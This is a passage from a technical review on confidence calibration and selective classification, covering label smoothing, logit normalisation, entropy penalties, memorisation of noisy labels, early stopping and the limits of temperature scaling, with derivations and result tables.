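The simpler margin is the top logit minus the second, and softmax confidence ranks inputs in the same order as the temperature approaches zero. On this mixture, a temperature close to zero would therefore have ranked the most confident predictions better than no scaling. ODIN's very high temperature would probably not have helped, since the maximum logit gives a similar order and failed. The best temperature for ranking depends on which inputs the user wants to reject, and calibrating on familiar images does not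 take that into account.

### Label smoothing and risk-coverage curves

In 2022 Zhu and colleagues studied how calibration methods affect the detection of wrong predictions. According to Xia and colleagues, Zhu's group found that label smoothing made this detection worse in convolutional networks, but tested only one amount of smoothing and did not explain the result.

Xia and colleagues extended the test to larger tasks. They trained a ResNet-50 and a small Vision Transformer on ImageNet, and a segmentation network on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. They changed only the smoothing weight α within each comparison, and avoided training methods that blend images and labels because these also soften the targets.

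On the whole test set, smoothing sometimes lowered the error rate slightly. As the threshold rose and coverage fell, the smoothed networks soon did worse than networks trained with plain cross-entropy, and more smoothing made them worse still. The difference was greatest at very low error limits. When errors were limited to 1% of accepted ImageNet photographs, all the smoothed networks had coverage close to zero.

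In one street scene, networks trained with and without smoothing both mistook part of a pavement for road. The network trained without smoothing ranked those pixels among its uncertain ones, while the smoothed network ranked them among its most certain. A driving system that slowed down for uncertain regions would have been warned only by the network trained without smoothing.

The researchers tested unfamiliar inputs by adding 50,889 sketches of ImageNet objects to 40,000 ordinary photographs. They then accepted only the 10% of images with the most confident predictions, or 9,088 images. The table shows how many of these were sketches and how many predictions were wrong.

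| Network and smoothing | Sketches accepted | Errors on photographs | Errors on sketches | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 1,148 | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
| ResNet-50, α = 0.1 | 1,666 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
| ResNet-50, α = 0.2 | 2,280 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% |
| ResNet-50, α = 0.3 | 2,362 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |
| Vision Transformer, none | 559 | 90 | 35 | 1.4% |
| Vision Transformer, α = 0.1 | 859 | 158 | 102 | 2.9% |
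| Vision Transformer, α = 0.3 | 1,470 | 254 | 294 | 6.0% |

Smoothing, which is meant to make a network more cautious, lowered confidence less on sketches than on photographs, even though sketches warranted more doubt. Sketches therefore moved up the confidence ranking. For the ResNet-50, a smoothing weight of 0.1 nearly doubled the errors on accepted photographs and quadrupled those on accepted sketches.

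The researchers also found worse ranking in smaller tests on CIFAR-100, film reviews and two tables of customer data. The effect was weaker on the customer data, where the networks made so few errors that the curves were unreliable. The review and customer tasks have only two classes, so no temperature applied afterwards could correct the ranking.

This damage may be common in published networks. Xia and colleagues list EfficientNet, DeiT, Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt among the ImageNet designs trained with label smoothing, and note that papers often do not mention using it. Earlier surveys found that many accurate networks, including several of these designs, were surprisingly bad at ranking their own errors.

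### Why smoothing damages the order

Smoothing the targets preserves the ranking. If the true probability of a class is q, smoothing turns it into (1 − α)q + α/K, which still rises with q. A network that matched these targets everywhere would rank its predictions perfectly, so the damage to the ranking must come from inputs that the network fits imperfectly.

Xia and colleagues explain it with the gradients of the loss. For one input, let pₖ be the network's probability for class k and qₖ the true one. The slopes of the average loss with respect to logit k are

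cross-entropy: pₖ − qₖ

label smoothing: pₖ − (1 − α)qₖ − α/K

Subtracting the first from the second leaves α(qₖ − 1/K). For the predicted class, qₖ is the probability that the prediction is right, so the difference is

α(1 − P_error − 1/K)

where P_error is the probability of an error. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so smoothing pushes the top logit down by this amount, compared with plain cross-entropy. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, the push is 0.0999 if the prediction is certainly right and 0.0499 if it has an even chance. If the prediction is certainly wrong, there is a tiny push upwards of 0.0001.

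For two inputs with identical outputs, the loss therefore lowers confidence on the one that is probably classified correctly but not on the one that is probably misclassified. The loss given earlier, −log p_y + α(z_y − z̄), shows the same effect for a single label. Its second term penalizes a high logit for the labelled class, but when the network is wrong, its confidence comes from another class's logit. The penalty even lowers the correct class's logit, which helps the wrong class keep its lead.

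The formula describes one training step from a given output, not the finished network. If a network has memorised its training labels, all its training predictions are right and the push is the same for all of them, so the researchers also looked at logits on new images. As the explanation predicts, errors in the smoothed networks had higher top logits than correct predictions with the same softmax confidence, while the two groups had similar top logits in networks trained without smoothing.

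### Logit normalisation

The height of the top logit thus contains information about errors that softmax ignores, and a different score can use it. Cattelan and Silva introduced such a score, called logit normalisation, in a study of published networks. It subtracts the average logit from every logit and divides the largest result by the overall size of the logits:

score = (z_max − z̄) / (Σₖ |zₖ − z̄|ᵖ)^(1/p)

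Xia and colleagues chose the power p from the whole numbers 1 to 8 by comparing risk-coverage curves on labelled validation data. Temperature does not affect this score, because a constant that multiplies all the logits cancels out.

Suppose a ten-class network gives one input logits of 5 and 3 for its two leading classes and −1 for the other eight, and gives a second input 9 and 7 for its leading classes and −2 for the rest. The top two logits differ by 2 in both cases, and the softmax confidences are nearly the same, at 0.87 and 0.88. Dividing each top logit by the p-norm of its logits, with p = 4, gives scores of 0.97 and 0.92, so the second input, which has the higher top logit, now ranks lower. In a smoothed network, the prediction for the second input is more likely to be wrong.

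Normalisation brought the smoothed Vision Transformer and the smoothed segmentation network close to their unsmoothed counterparts, and it greatly improved the smoothed ResNet-50. Developers could then keep any gain in accuracy from smoothing and still reject errors effectively. Normalisation made little difference to the networks trained without smoothing, as the explanation also predicts, because their top logits carry no extra information about errors. In one street scene, however, a large misclassified area stayed near the top of the ranking after normalisation, with or without smoothing.

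The normalised score is not a probability, so a system that needs both a reliable ranking and a calibrated confidence would have to use labelled data to convert the score into a probability.

### Whether an entropy penalty does the same harm

For the top class, with confidence p, an entropy penalty adds a slope of

βp(log p + H)

which is never negative, so the penalty pushes the top logit down or leaves it alone. The size of the push depends only on the network's output. Two inputs with the same probabilities get the same push, even if one prediction is right and the other wrong, so the formula of Xia and colleagues does not apply to the penalty as it stands.

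This does not show that the penalty is harmless, because label smoothing is also equivalent to full-strength cross-entropy plus a separate penalty, KL(u‖p) with weight α / (1 − α). The slope of that penalty for the top logit is

(α / (1 − α)) × (p − 1/K)

which also depends only on the output. The error probability appears in the earlier formula because smoothing weakens the cross-entropy term as well as adding a penalty, and the comparison there was with cross-entropy at full strength. Since smoothing damages the ranking in practice, a penalty can evidently do so even if its own gradient takes no account of errors.

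The two penalties act on different predictions. The table shows how strongly each one pushes down the top logit with two classes and a penalty weight of 1.

| Confidence | Entropy penalty | Smoothing written as a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Smoothing acts most strongly on near-certain predictions, which are the ones that remain when a user accepts only a few answers. The entropy penalty acts only weakly on them, so it may do less harm at low coverage. But cross-entropy also acts weakly on them, so even a weak penalty could narrow the difference in confidence between clear and doubtful inputs.

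Xia and colleagues tested only label smoothing, so only experiments can settle whether an entropy penalty also makes selective classification worse. There is reason for caution, because Zhu and colleagues found, according to Liang, Peng and Sun, that recent calibration methods can do so. A developer who uses an entropy penalty can check for this damage by plotting risk-coverage curves for networks trained with and without the penalty, since a lower ECE would not reveal it.

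## Mislabelled training examples: memorisation and softened targets

If a training photograph of a dog carries the label "cat", cross-entropy pushes the network towards certainty in the wrong class. But a network usually learns the patterns that most labels follow before it learns the exceptions, so for a while it gives the false label a low probability. With enough training, it memorises the label and predicts "cat" for that photograph with high confidence.

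False labels are common in datasets collected from the web. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (Li and Zhu, 2024) lists estimated noise rates (the share of labels that are false) of about 8% for a set of animal photographs, 18% for one of food, 20% for the general collection WebVision and 38.5% for Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs.

### Learning the pattern, then the exceptions

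In 2017 Zhang and colleagues showed that deep networks can fit arbitrary labels, and Arpit and colleagues found that networks learn simple patterns before they fit noise. In 2020 Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues tracked how often a network predicted the true class of mislabelled examples during training, and how often it predicted the false label.

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) repeated this measurement in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. They replaced between 20% and 80% of the MNIST training labels with random wrong digits, then trained a small network for 200 epochs (passes through the data). The table gives averages over ten runs, with test accuracy measured against true labels.

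| False labels | Mislabelled digits given their true class at epoch 5 | Epoch when half were memorised | Memorised by epoch 200 | Best test accuracy | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 18 | 97.9% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 20 | 98.0% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 21 | 97.4% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 23 | 96.2% | 86.3% | 20.0% |

At epoch 5 the network predicted the false label for at most 3% of the mislabelled digits. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, then fell as the network memorised the false labels. Final test accuracy was close to the share of correct training labels, much as if each test digit had taken the label of one similar training digit. The memorised predictions were also confident. At epoch 200, the average entropy of predictions on the training data was below 6% of its maximum, even when 80% of the labels were false.

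A calculation explains why false labels get low probability early in training. Suppose the network at first gives all clear photographs of dogs the same output. The average loss on these photographs is then lowest when the output matches the proportion of each label among them. With ten classes and 40% of labels replaced at random by other classes, "dog" gets a probability of 0.60 and every other class gets 0.044. The loss is 0.51 on a photograph labelled "dog" and 3.11 on one labelled "cat".

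In this phase the network is underconfident about the true class, because it predicts "dog" correctly every time but with a confidence of only 0.60. With 80% false labels, that confidence would be 0.20. In Baygorrea and Gomes's runs at that noise rate, average confidence on the training data did not reach 0.6 until around epoch 30, long after test accuracy had peaked at 86%.

False labels are harder to recognise if the mistakes all favour one class. If 40% of the dogs are labelled "wolf", the network's early output for a dog is 0.60 dog and 0.40 wolf, so the loss is 0.51 for a correct label and 0.92 for a false one. Baygorrea and Gomes tested this kind of noise by replacing 40% of the labels with the next digit. After one epoch, the network already predicted the false label for 21% of the mislabelled digits. It had memorised hardly any of them, and mostly predicted the next digit for part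 of each class regardless of the individual labels. Human annotators also tend to confuse similar classes, so random replacement is an easy case.

### What an entropy penalty does in each phase

In the first phase, an entropy penalty lowers confidence that is already too low. In the example with 40% random noise, it reduces the probability of "dog" from 0.60 to 0.54 with β = 0.1 and to 0.39 with β = 0.5. Label smoothing with α = 0.1 reduces it to 0.55. The predicted class stays the same.

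Memorisation starts from the difference between one example's label and the labels of similar examples. Write e for the recorded label as a list with a 1 for that class and 0 for the others, and q for the average of these lists over all the dog photographs. Training pushes the logits of one photograph by

e − p + β∇H(p)

where p is the shared output and ∇H(p) lists the slopes of its entropy with respect to the logits. Once the shared output has settled, the average push over the group is zero, so q − p + β∇H(p) = 0. Subtracting this leaves a push on the individual photograph of

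e − q

The weight β cancels because the penalty depends only on the output, which is the same for every photograph in the group. The penalty therefore does not slow memorisation at the start. Label smoothing slows it slightly, because the same calculation gives a push of (1 − α)(e − q), which is 10% weaker at α = 0.1.

The entropy penalty takes effect as the output probabilities move apart. As the model's prediction for the mislabelled photograph shifts from "dog" to "cat", it passes through an even split, which the penalty favours. The penalty holds down the probability of "cat" only after it exceeds that of "dog". If training continues to the optimum, every fitted example reaches the same finite confidence, as derived earlier, whether its label is true or false.

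A lasting difference in confidence between correctly labelled and mislabelled examples must therefore have another cause. The network may not have fitted all its training labels, training may have stopped early, or a mislabelled photograph may share so many features with correctly labelled ones that they limit the network's confidence in the wrong label. An entropy penalty preserves the difference only to the extent that it slows memorisation.

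Han and colleagues' experiment with randomly relabelled CIFAR classes fits this account. The entropy penalty hardly changed the ECE on relabelled images, while label smoothing reduced it considerably. The penalty might have had more effect with a larger β.

A network that fits nearly all of its noisy labels can still be slightly less confident on mislabelled examples than on correctly labelled ones. In further runs with another optimiser, Baygorrea and Gomes trained until the network fitted at least 99.9% of the noisy labels. They scored each prediction with a measure that, at high confidence, nearly equals entropy divided by its maximum. Mislabelled digits scored between 0.008 and 0.009, while correctly labelled digits scored 0.0026 when 20% of labels were false and 0.0073 when 80% were. These differences are too small for most users to act on.

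### Label smoothing with 20% false labels

Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, noted that smoothing might help by preventing overconfidence in any single label, or might hurt because it has the same average effect as adding more random labels. They replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones and trained residual networks with different amounts of smoothing. The table gives results for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100. The middle columns cover the mislabelled training images, and the last column covers test images with correct labels.

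| α | Correctly labelled: true class predicted | Mislabelled: true class predicted | Mislabelled: false label predicted | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.8% | 39.9% | 17.9% | 0.111 |
| 0.1 | 88.0% | 48.6% | 12.3% | 0.108 |
| 0.2 | 88.3% | 53.0% | 8.3% | 0.156 |

With smoothing at α = 0.1, test accuracy rose from 57.1% to 60.7%, and the network memorised 31% fewer false labels. That reduction is far larger than a 10% weaker push towards the given labels would suggest. Lukasik and colleagues argue that smoothing helps by shrinking the weights. In a linear model trained with squared error on centred data, it multiplies every weight by exactly 1 − α. In a linear softmax model, the term that smoothing adds to the loss is smallest when all the weights are zero. Smaller weights should make it harder for a network to single out individual images.

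They illustrated this with two classes of points in a plane. Relabelling 5% of one class pulled the boundary towards that class, and smoothing moved it back. An ordinary penalty on the weights also moved it back, so the benefit may not be specific to softened targets.

The network in the table memorised less than a fifth of its false labels even without smoothing, while the MNIST network memorised nearly all of its own. The experiment in the table therefore shows that smoothing helps when fitting is incomplete, but not that it would still help with much longer training or a larger network.

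The best amount of smoothing also differed for accuracy and calibration. On both CIFAR datasets, accuracy kept improving as α rose well above the noise rate, but the ECE in the table was already much worse at 0.2. On ImageNet, smoothing raised accuracy only slightly, from 70.9% to 71.6% at the best α, 0.2. *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026) tested a text classifier on sentences with noisy difficulty labels and found that an α of 0.1 worked best, while values of 0.15 and above made predictions worse.

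### Negative smoothing at higher noise rates

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *To Smooth or Not?* that random label noise already smooths the labels, so developers should use negative smoothing when the noise rate is high. Negative smoothing uses the usual label-smoothing formula with α below zero. With three classes and α = −0.3, the targets are 1.2 for the labelled class and −0.1 for each of the others.

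For K classes, a share ε of labels replaced by random wrong ones, and a best smoothing weight α\* on clean data, they derive the best weight on noisy data:

α = ((K − 1)α\* − Kε) / ((K − 1) − Kε)

With ten classes and α\* = 0.1, this is positive only if fewer than 9% of the labels are false. With α\* = 0 and 40% false labels, it is −0.8, which in the dog example raises the average target for "dog" from 0.60 to exactly 1 and lowers the average for every other class to 0.

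The formula assumes that the loss averages over all the labels an input could have received. A real training image usually has one label, so the formula describes the early phase better than memorisation. Lukasik and colleagues point out that when the loss does average over labels, positive smoothing never changes which class is most probable, so differences in accuracy must come from training on limited data.

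The table gives test accuracy in Wei and colleagues' experiments with randomly replaced labels.

| Data and false labels | Best positive α | No smoothing | Best negative α |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 88.9% | 85.1% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 82.1% | 80.4% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 74.2% | 75.3% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 54.3% | 48.0% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 41.6% | 38.1% | 46.5% |

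Positive smoothing again beat no smoothing at 20% noise, the rate that Lukasik and colleagues used, so the two papers do not conflict there. Positive smoothing was worse than none only on CIFAR-10 with 60% false labels. Negative smoothing did better than positive at noise rates of 40% and above, but the comparison favoured it somewhat because the researchers tried six negative values and only three positive ones, all 0.4 or higher. With labels from human annotators, the advantage of negative smoothing was less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and Clothing1M, and nearly three points on CIFAR-100.

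Negative smoothing achieves these gains in accuracy but pushes the network towards overconfidence. With targets of 1.2, −0.1 and −0.1, the loss on a single example falls without limit as the predicted probabilities of the two classes other than the label approach zero. In this sense, negative smoothing is the opposite of an entropy penalty. To avoid poor solutions, Wei and colleagues sometimes started from a network already trained with cross-entropy.

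They report that negative smoothing raised confidence in correct predictions and lowered it in wrong ones, which would be ideal for selective classification. However, they define confidence as the probability of the true class minus the average probability of the others. On a wrong prediction, this number is lowest when the true class has zero probability, as when the network is certain of a wrong class. The lower confidence on wrong predictions could therefore mean that the network was more certain of its mistakes, which the paper warns negative smoothing can cause.

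### Targets from the network's own predictions

A third approach replaces the uniform distribution with the network's own prediction. Early in training that prediction is often right where the label is false. Supporters of this approach argue that targets should move towards low entropy as the predictions become reliable, and that penalising confidence wastes what the network has learned. The target is

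(1 − ε)e + εp

where ε now measures trust in the prediction. If training treats this target as fixed at each step, the push on the logits is (1 − ε)(e − p). This has the same direction as with ordinary cross-entropy and is only weaker, so the network still moves towards the false label.

To reverse the push towards a wrong label, the target has to be more confident than the prediction. Suppose the network gives a photograph labelled "cat" probabilities of 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for cat and 0.1 for wolf. If the prediction has a weight of ε = 0.9 in the target, the target for dog is 0.63, so training lowers its probability. If a temperature of 0.5 first sharpens the prediction to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, the target for dog becomes 0.82 and training raises its probability. Some methods therefore use a temperature below 1, and increase ε as training proceeds and as the entropy of the prediction falls.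 These methods can also override the correct label of an unusual cat that the network confidently mistakes for a dog.

Wei and colleagues compared two methods that use the network's predictions. Bootstrapping (2014) mixes the current prediction into the target. Early-learning regularisation (Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2020) pulls the output towards an average of the network's earlier predictions. The table shows the best test accuracy each method reached on CIFAR-10.

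| Method | 20% false labels | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 86.5% | 82.7% | 74.0% |
| Positive smoothing | 90.2% | 83.8% | 75.0% |
| Negative smoothing | 89.1% | 84.9% | 77.8% |
| Bootstrapping | 86.1% | 81.7% | 75.3% |
| Early-learning regularisation | 92.6% | 91.3% | 88.9% |

Bootstrapping performed almost the same as cross-entropy, as expected if it mainly weakens the push towards the given label. Early-learning regularisation did far better than either kind of smoothing, and its advantage grew with the noise rate. Evidently, what the network had learned before memorisation was a more useful target than a uniform distribution. The experiment did not measure calibration, so it does not show whether the network's confidence was more reliable.

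Recent work has looked for other ways to treat examples differently. *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) shows that learning a distribution over a network's weights, instead of single values, in effect smooths each label by its own amount. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) penalises memorisation more directly. It adds an output layer trained to predict random labels, which is possible only by memorising, and penalises the network when this layer succeeds. On ImageNet with 10% false labels, the penalty reduced a Vision Transformer's fit to the false labels, while its accuracy on correctly labelled training images stayed high even under strong penalties.

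### False labels on rare inputs

All these methods depend on similar examples with correct labels. In *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, Liu (2021) analysed inputs that appear different numbers of times in the training data, each time with an independently drawn label. A network that memorises such an input gives each label a probability equal to its share of the labels drawn for that input.

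With two classes and a 20% noise rate, an input that appears once has a 20% chance of a false label. The chance that most of an input's labels are false falls to 10% if it appears three times and about 1% if it appears eleven times. Liu proved that memorising false labels lowers overall accuracy more on frequent inputs than on rare inputs, but is also easier to repair on frequent ones. Loss correction, which uses the noise rate to undo the average effect of false labels, improves on memorisation for frequent inputs with high probability, but has a substantial chance of doing worse on rare inputs.

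Softening the targets does not solve this problem, because it changes a rare input's only label in the same way whether that label is right or wrong.

### Finding false labels by their probability

A network tends to give false labels low probability early in training, which can help a developer find them. In confident learning, introduced by Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, the developer gets predictions for each example from a network that has not trained on it. The threshold for each class is the average predicted probability of that class across the examples with that label. An example labelled "cat" is suspect if its predicted probability of "dog" exceeds the threshold for "dog".

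Margin tracking, from a 2020 paper by Pleiss and colleagues, is a way to find training examples that may be mislabelled. At every epoch, it subtracts the largest other logit from the logit of the recorded label, then averages these differences for each example. A low average suggests that the label is wrong. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, this method reached 81.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 60% false labels, compared with 74.0% for cross-entropy.

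Baygorrea and Gomes measured how well simpler scores separated mislabelled digits from correctly labelled ones. The table gives the AUROC for average loss on the recorded label and for average confidence. High loss and low confidence are each treated as signs of a wrong label.

| Score | Epochs averaged | 20% false labels | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on recorded label | First 10 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.977 |
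| Loss on recorded label | First 50 | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.722 |
| Confidence | First 10 | 0.690 | 0.659 | 0.642 | 0.605 |
| Confidence | First 50 | 0.889 | 0.786 | 0.697 | 0.587 |

The loss identified mislabelled digits almost perfectly before the network memorised them, but much less well afterwards at high noise rates. Confidence identified them poorly in the first ten epochs, because a network can confidently predict the true class of a mislabelled digit. Most MNIST digits are easy to read, so few correctly labelled ones have a high early loss. On CIFAR-10, Liu found that the losses of correctly labelled and mislabelled photographs overlapped as training went on. Guo's ImageNet ranking, which mixed false labels with difficult but correctly labelled images, is a better indication of results on varied photographs than the MNIST results are.

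A temperature applied after training divides every margin by the same number, so the order of the margins stays the same. But it can change which examples confident learning flags, because probabilities and their averages do not shrink in proportion. Suppose a two-class network gives half the images labelled "dog" a logit gap of 4 in favour of dog and the other half a gap of 1. The threshold for dogs is then 0.857. An image labelled "cat" with a gap of 2 in favour of dog has a dog probability of 0.881, so confident learning flags it. At T = 3, the threshold falls to 0.687 and the image's dog probability to 0.661, so the method no longer flags it.

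Softened training narrows the difference in loss between true and false labels. In the example with 40% random noise, the difference in the early phase falls from 2.60 to 2.40 with smoothing of α = 0.1, and to 1.75 with an entropy penalty of β = 0.5. False labels still have the higher loss in this idealised group. Smoothing could still help detection by delaying memorisation, which would give a developer more epochs in which the loss is informative.

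### Stopping before memorisation

Early stopping avoids most of the damage if the developer can tell when to stop. Baygorrea and Gomes compared several stopping rules by how far test accuracy fell short of its best value. Training to the end left test accuracy 12 to 66 percentage points short, depending on the noise rate. Stopping when accuracy peaked on 1,000 held-out digits left test accuracy at most 2 points short, even though these digits had false labels at the same rate as the training data. The network cannot memorise labels it has not trained on, so its accuracy on them still falls when memorisation begins.

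A rule based only on the spread of the predictions was much less reliable. It stopped training when a score combining entropy with distance from the uniform distribution peaked. The result was less than half a point worse with 20% or 40% false labels, but 31 points worse with 60% and 60 points worse with 80%. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.5 or 2 also moved the peak, in some conditions by more than 20 epochs. Average confidence rises both when a network learns the true pattern and when it memorises, so its level does not show which is happening.

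Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, proposed a test for memorisation that needs no true labels. At each stage of training, they gave a small batch of images random labels, took one training step on a copy of the network, and measured how far the loss on the batch fell. A large fall means the network memorises easily. Across many networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise, the average fall had a correlation of 0.88 with the share of false labels the network had fitted.

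They also trained two networks on a single photograph of a deer labelled "cat". A network previously trained on correct labels took 99 steps to memorise the false label, while one trained with 50% noise took two. CIFAR-10 networks selected for a low score on the researchers' test and high training accuracy had an average test accuracy of 76.2%, compared with 77.9% for networks selected with access to the true labels.

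## Fitting a temperature when classes overlap or labels are wrong

If two classes overlap, there may be no temperature that gives the right probabilities. Even when a good temperature exists, the usual fit can produce a harmful one if some calibration labels are wrong.

### Two overlapping classes among many

Chidambaram and Ge proved a limit on temperature scaling and introduced it with a one-dimensional example. Each of K classes covers an interval of length 1 on the number line. The classes come in overlapping pairs, and each pair lies far from the others. An input where classes A and B overlap belongs to either with probability 0.5, so the ideal output is 0.5 for each and zero for the rest.

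Each training input in the overlap has a single label, with A and B labels mixed at random. A network that has fitted all of these labels gives A a probability near 1 close to some training points and B a probability near 1 close to others. Near a point labelled A, raising the temperature moves probability from A to all the other classes, not just B.

If A and B overlap completely and the network's top logit exceeds every other logit by the same amount, the best temperature lowers confidence to 0.5 and leaves the other half split equally among the remaining K − 1 classes. The average loss is then ½ log(K − 1) higher than that of the ideal output.

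| Classes | Probability of top class | Probability of the class it overlaps | Excess loss at best temperature | Excess loss of uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.056 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 2.30 | 3.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 3.45 | 6.21 |

By the theorem, the scaled network's excess loss grows at least in proportion to log K, as it does for uniform guessing. Chidambaram and Ge therefore call the network asymptotically no better than random. This describes only the rate of growth, and in the table, the scaled network with 1,000 classes has little more than half the excess loss of guessing.

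The network's confidence of 0.5 in this example is also correct, because the network is right half the time. Its ECE is therefore zero, and only the other probabilities are wrong. Those errors matter to a user who wants to know the second most likely class, but not to one who only needs a threshold for rejecting answers.

Partial overlap makes the confidence less accurate, much as in the example of daytime and night-time photographs. If half of the inputs lie in an overlap and the network gives the same logit gap for every input, the best temperature gives every prediction a confidence of 0.75. The ECE is then zero, even though the correct confidence is 1 outside the overlap and 0.5 inside it.

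### What the theorem assumes

The general version of the theorem covers inputs with any number of dimensions. It assumes that the classes are roughly equal in size and that many of them overlap with a few others. The result holds even if the developer chooses the temperature using the true class probabilities, so a larger calibration set would not help.

The remaining assumptions are about the network. On every training example, the labelled class's logit must exceed the others by more than log K, which is 4.6 for 100 classes. The average gaps of 13 to 16 reported earlier are far larger. The labelled class's logit must also change little in a small neighbourhood around many of the training points. To check this, Chidambaram and Ge moved each training image in 500 random directions and found that the average logit gap hardly changed. They described this as only an initial justification. Moving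 a photograph in a random direction mostly adds noise, so the result is weak evidence of how the network treats another natural photograph of a similar object.

The theorem's most doubtful assumption is that the logits of all the other classes stay within a fixed distance of one another. This holds if the network gives the overlapping class about the same logit as any other wrong class. But real networks often give a wolf-like dog a higher logit for "wolf" than for "lorry", and temperature scaling can use that difference. With ten classes and logits of 14 for A, 8 for B and 0 for the rest, the best temperature is about 3.9. It gives A a probability of 0.70 and B 0.15, and the excess loss is 0.44 instead of 1.10. The theorem therefore applies more to networks that have memorised arbitrary labels than to networks that have learned which classes resemble each other.

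### Why Mixup escapes

Mixup is a training method that blends pairs of examples. It draws a number λ between 0 and 1, forms the input λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, and trains the network with the loss

−λ log p(y₁) − (1 − λ) log p(y₂)

where p(y₁) and p(y₂) are the probabilities that the network gives to the two labels. A blend of 70% dog and 30% cat therefore has a target of 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for cat.

In the one-dimensional example, Mixup can produce the same blended input in the overlap from many pairs of training points. Some pairs give targets weighted mostly towards A and others towards B. No single output fits all of these targets, so the loss is lowest at their average, which gives substantial probability to both A and B and almost none to the distant classes. In ordinary training, each point has just one label, which the network can memorise. Chidambaram and Ge proved that the excess loss with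 Mixup stays below a constant however many classes there are, though it need not be zero.

The proof uses a modified form of Mixup that blends only nearby points and, for inputs with d dimensions, blends d + 1 of them at a time. CIFAR images have 3,072 pixel values each, so this would mean blending 3,073 images. Chidambaram and Ge conjecture that blending two is enough for real networks. The proof also assumes that classes without overlap lie far apart and that the blended points cover nearly all of the data. *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) cites an earlier experimental finding by Thulasidasan and colleagues that ordinary Mixup improved calibration across various architectures and datasets.

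### Losses worse than guessing

Chidambaram and Ge tested their theory on two overlapping Gaussian classes and on images with false labels. They trained ResNeXt-50 networks on the images, without the usual regularisation, until the networks fitted every training label. The table gives NLL, averaged over five runs. The fourth and fifth columns are this report's own calculations, explained below.

| Data and false labels | Ordinary training | Reported after scaling | Uniform guessing | Estimate at best temperature | Mixup |
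|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.30 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, 25% | 3.53 | 3.21 | 2.30 | 1.5 | 1.31 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 6.57 | 5.95 | 2.30 | 1.9 | 1.77 |
| CIFAR-100, none | 6.02 | 5.50 | 4.61 | 2.8 | 2.46 |
| CIFAR-100, 25% | 6.97 | 6.38 | 4.61 | 3.0 | 2.98 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 8.78 | 8.02 | 4.61 | 3.5 | 3.54 |
| SVHN, none | 0.76 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 0.4 | 0.34 |
| SVHN, 25% | 1.84 | 1.68 | 2.30 | 1.0 | 0.86 |
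| SVHN, 50% | 4.61 | 4.18 | 2.30 | 1.8 | 1.50 |

The scaled figures behind Mixup's apparent wide lead cannot be the best that scaling can do. A high enough temperature brings the loss arbitrarily close to log K, the loss of uniform guessing, so a temperature that minimised the loss on the test data could never do worse than guessing. Six of the nine reported figures exceed that loss. In the Gaussian experiment, one scaled network had an NLL of 4.30, compared with 0.69 for guessing between two classes.

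The loss is convex in 1/T, so a poor local minimum cannot be the cause. *Local Temperature Scaling for Probability Calibration* (2020) proves that the minimum lies at a finite temperature if the labelled classes have higher logits than the average class, and otherwise where every class gets the same probability.

A mismatch between calibration and test labels might explain some of the figures, but it can hardly explain those for CIFAR-100 without added noise, where scaling left the loss at 5.50 and guessing uniformly gives 4.61. A better clue is in the paper's appendix, where scaling cut the loss by 8% to 10% in all nine settings, although the networks differed greatly in how overconfident they were. When a network is nearly certain of everything, almost all of its loss comes from mistakes, and the loss on each mistake is roughly the logit gap divided by the temperature. A cut of 9% therefore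 implies a temperature of about 1.1 in every setting. But for CIFAR-10 with 50% false labels, a similar calculation suggests that the best temperature was about 6.

In the GitHub discussion thread *ECE Increasing*, austinmw (2022) reported an "optimal" temperature of 1.229 that raised the loss from 0.645 to 0.779 on the data used for the fit. A true optimum cannot raise that loss, because a temperature of 1 would leave it unchanged. The optimiser most likely stopped too early, though the figures alone do not prove it. One reply suggested a larger step size or more iterations. Berta and colleagues found that Guo and colleagues' original code did not always converge. The Lightning UQ Box library's version, adapted from Pleiss's code, uses a default step size of 0.01 and at most 50 iterations (*Source code for lightning_uq_box.uq_methods.temp_scaling*). *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) finds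 the optimal temperature by halving the search interval 30 times, which takes little computation.

Chidambaram and Ge give another explanation for why scaling hardly changed the ECE. They write that only a large temperature would have changed it substantially, and that such a temperature would not minimise NLL. This is inconsistent with their own results wherever the loss exceeds log K, because a large enough temperature would have lowered that loss.

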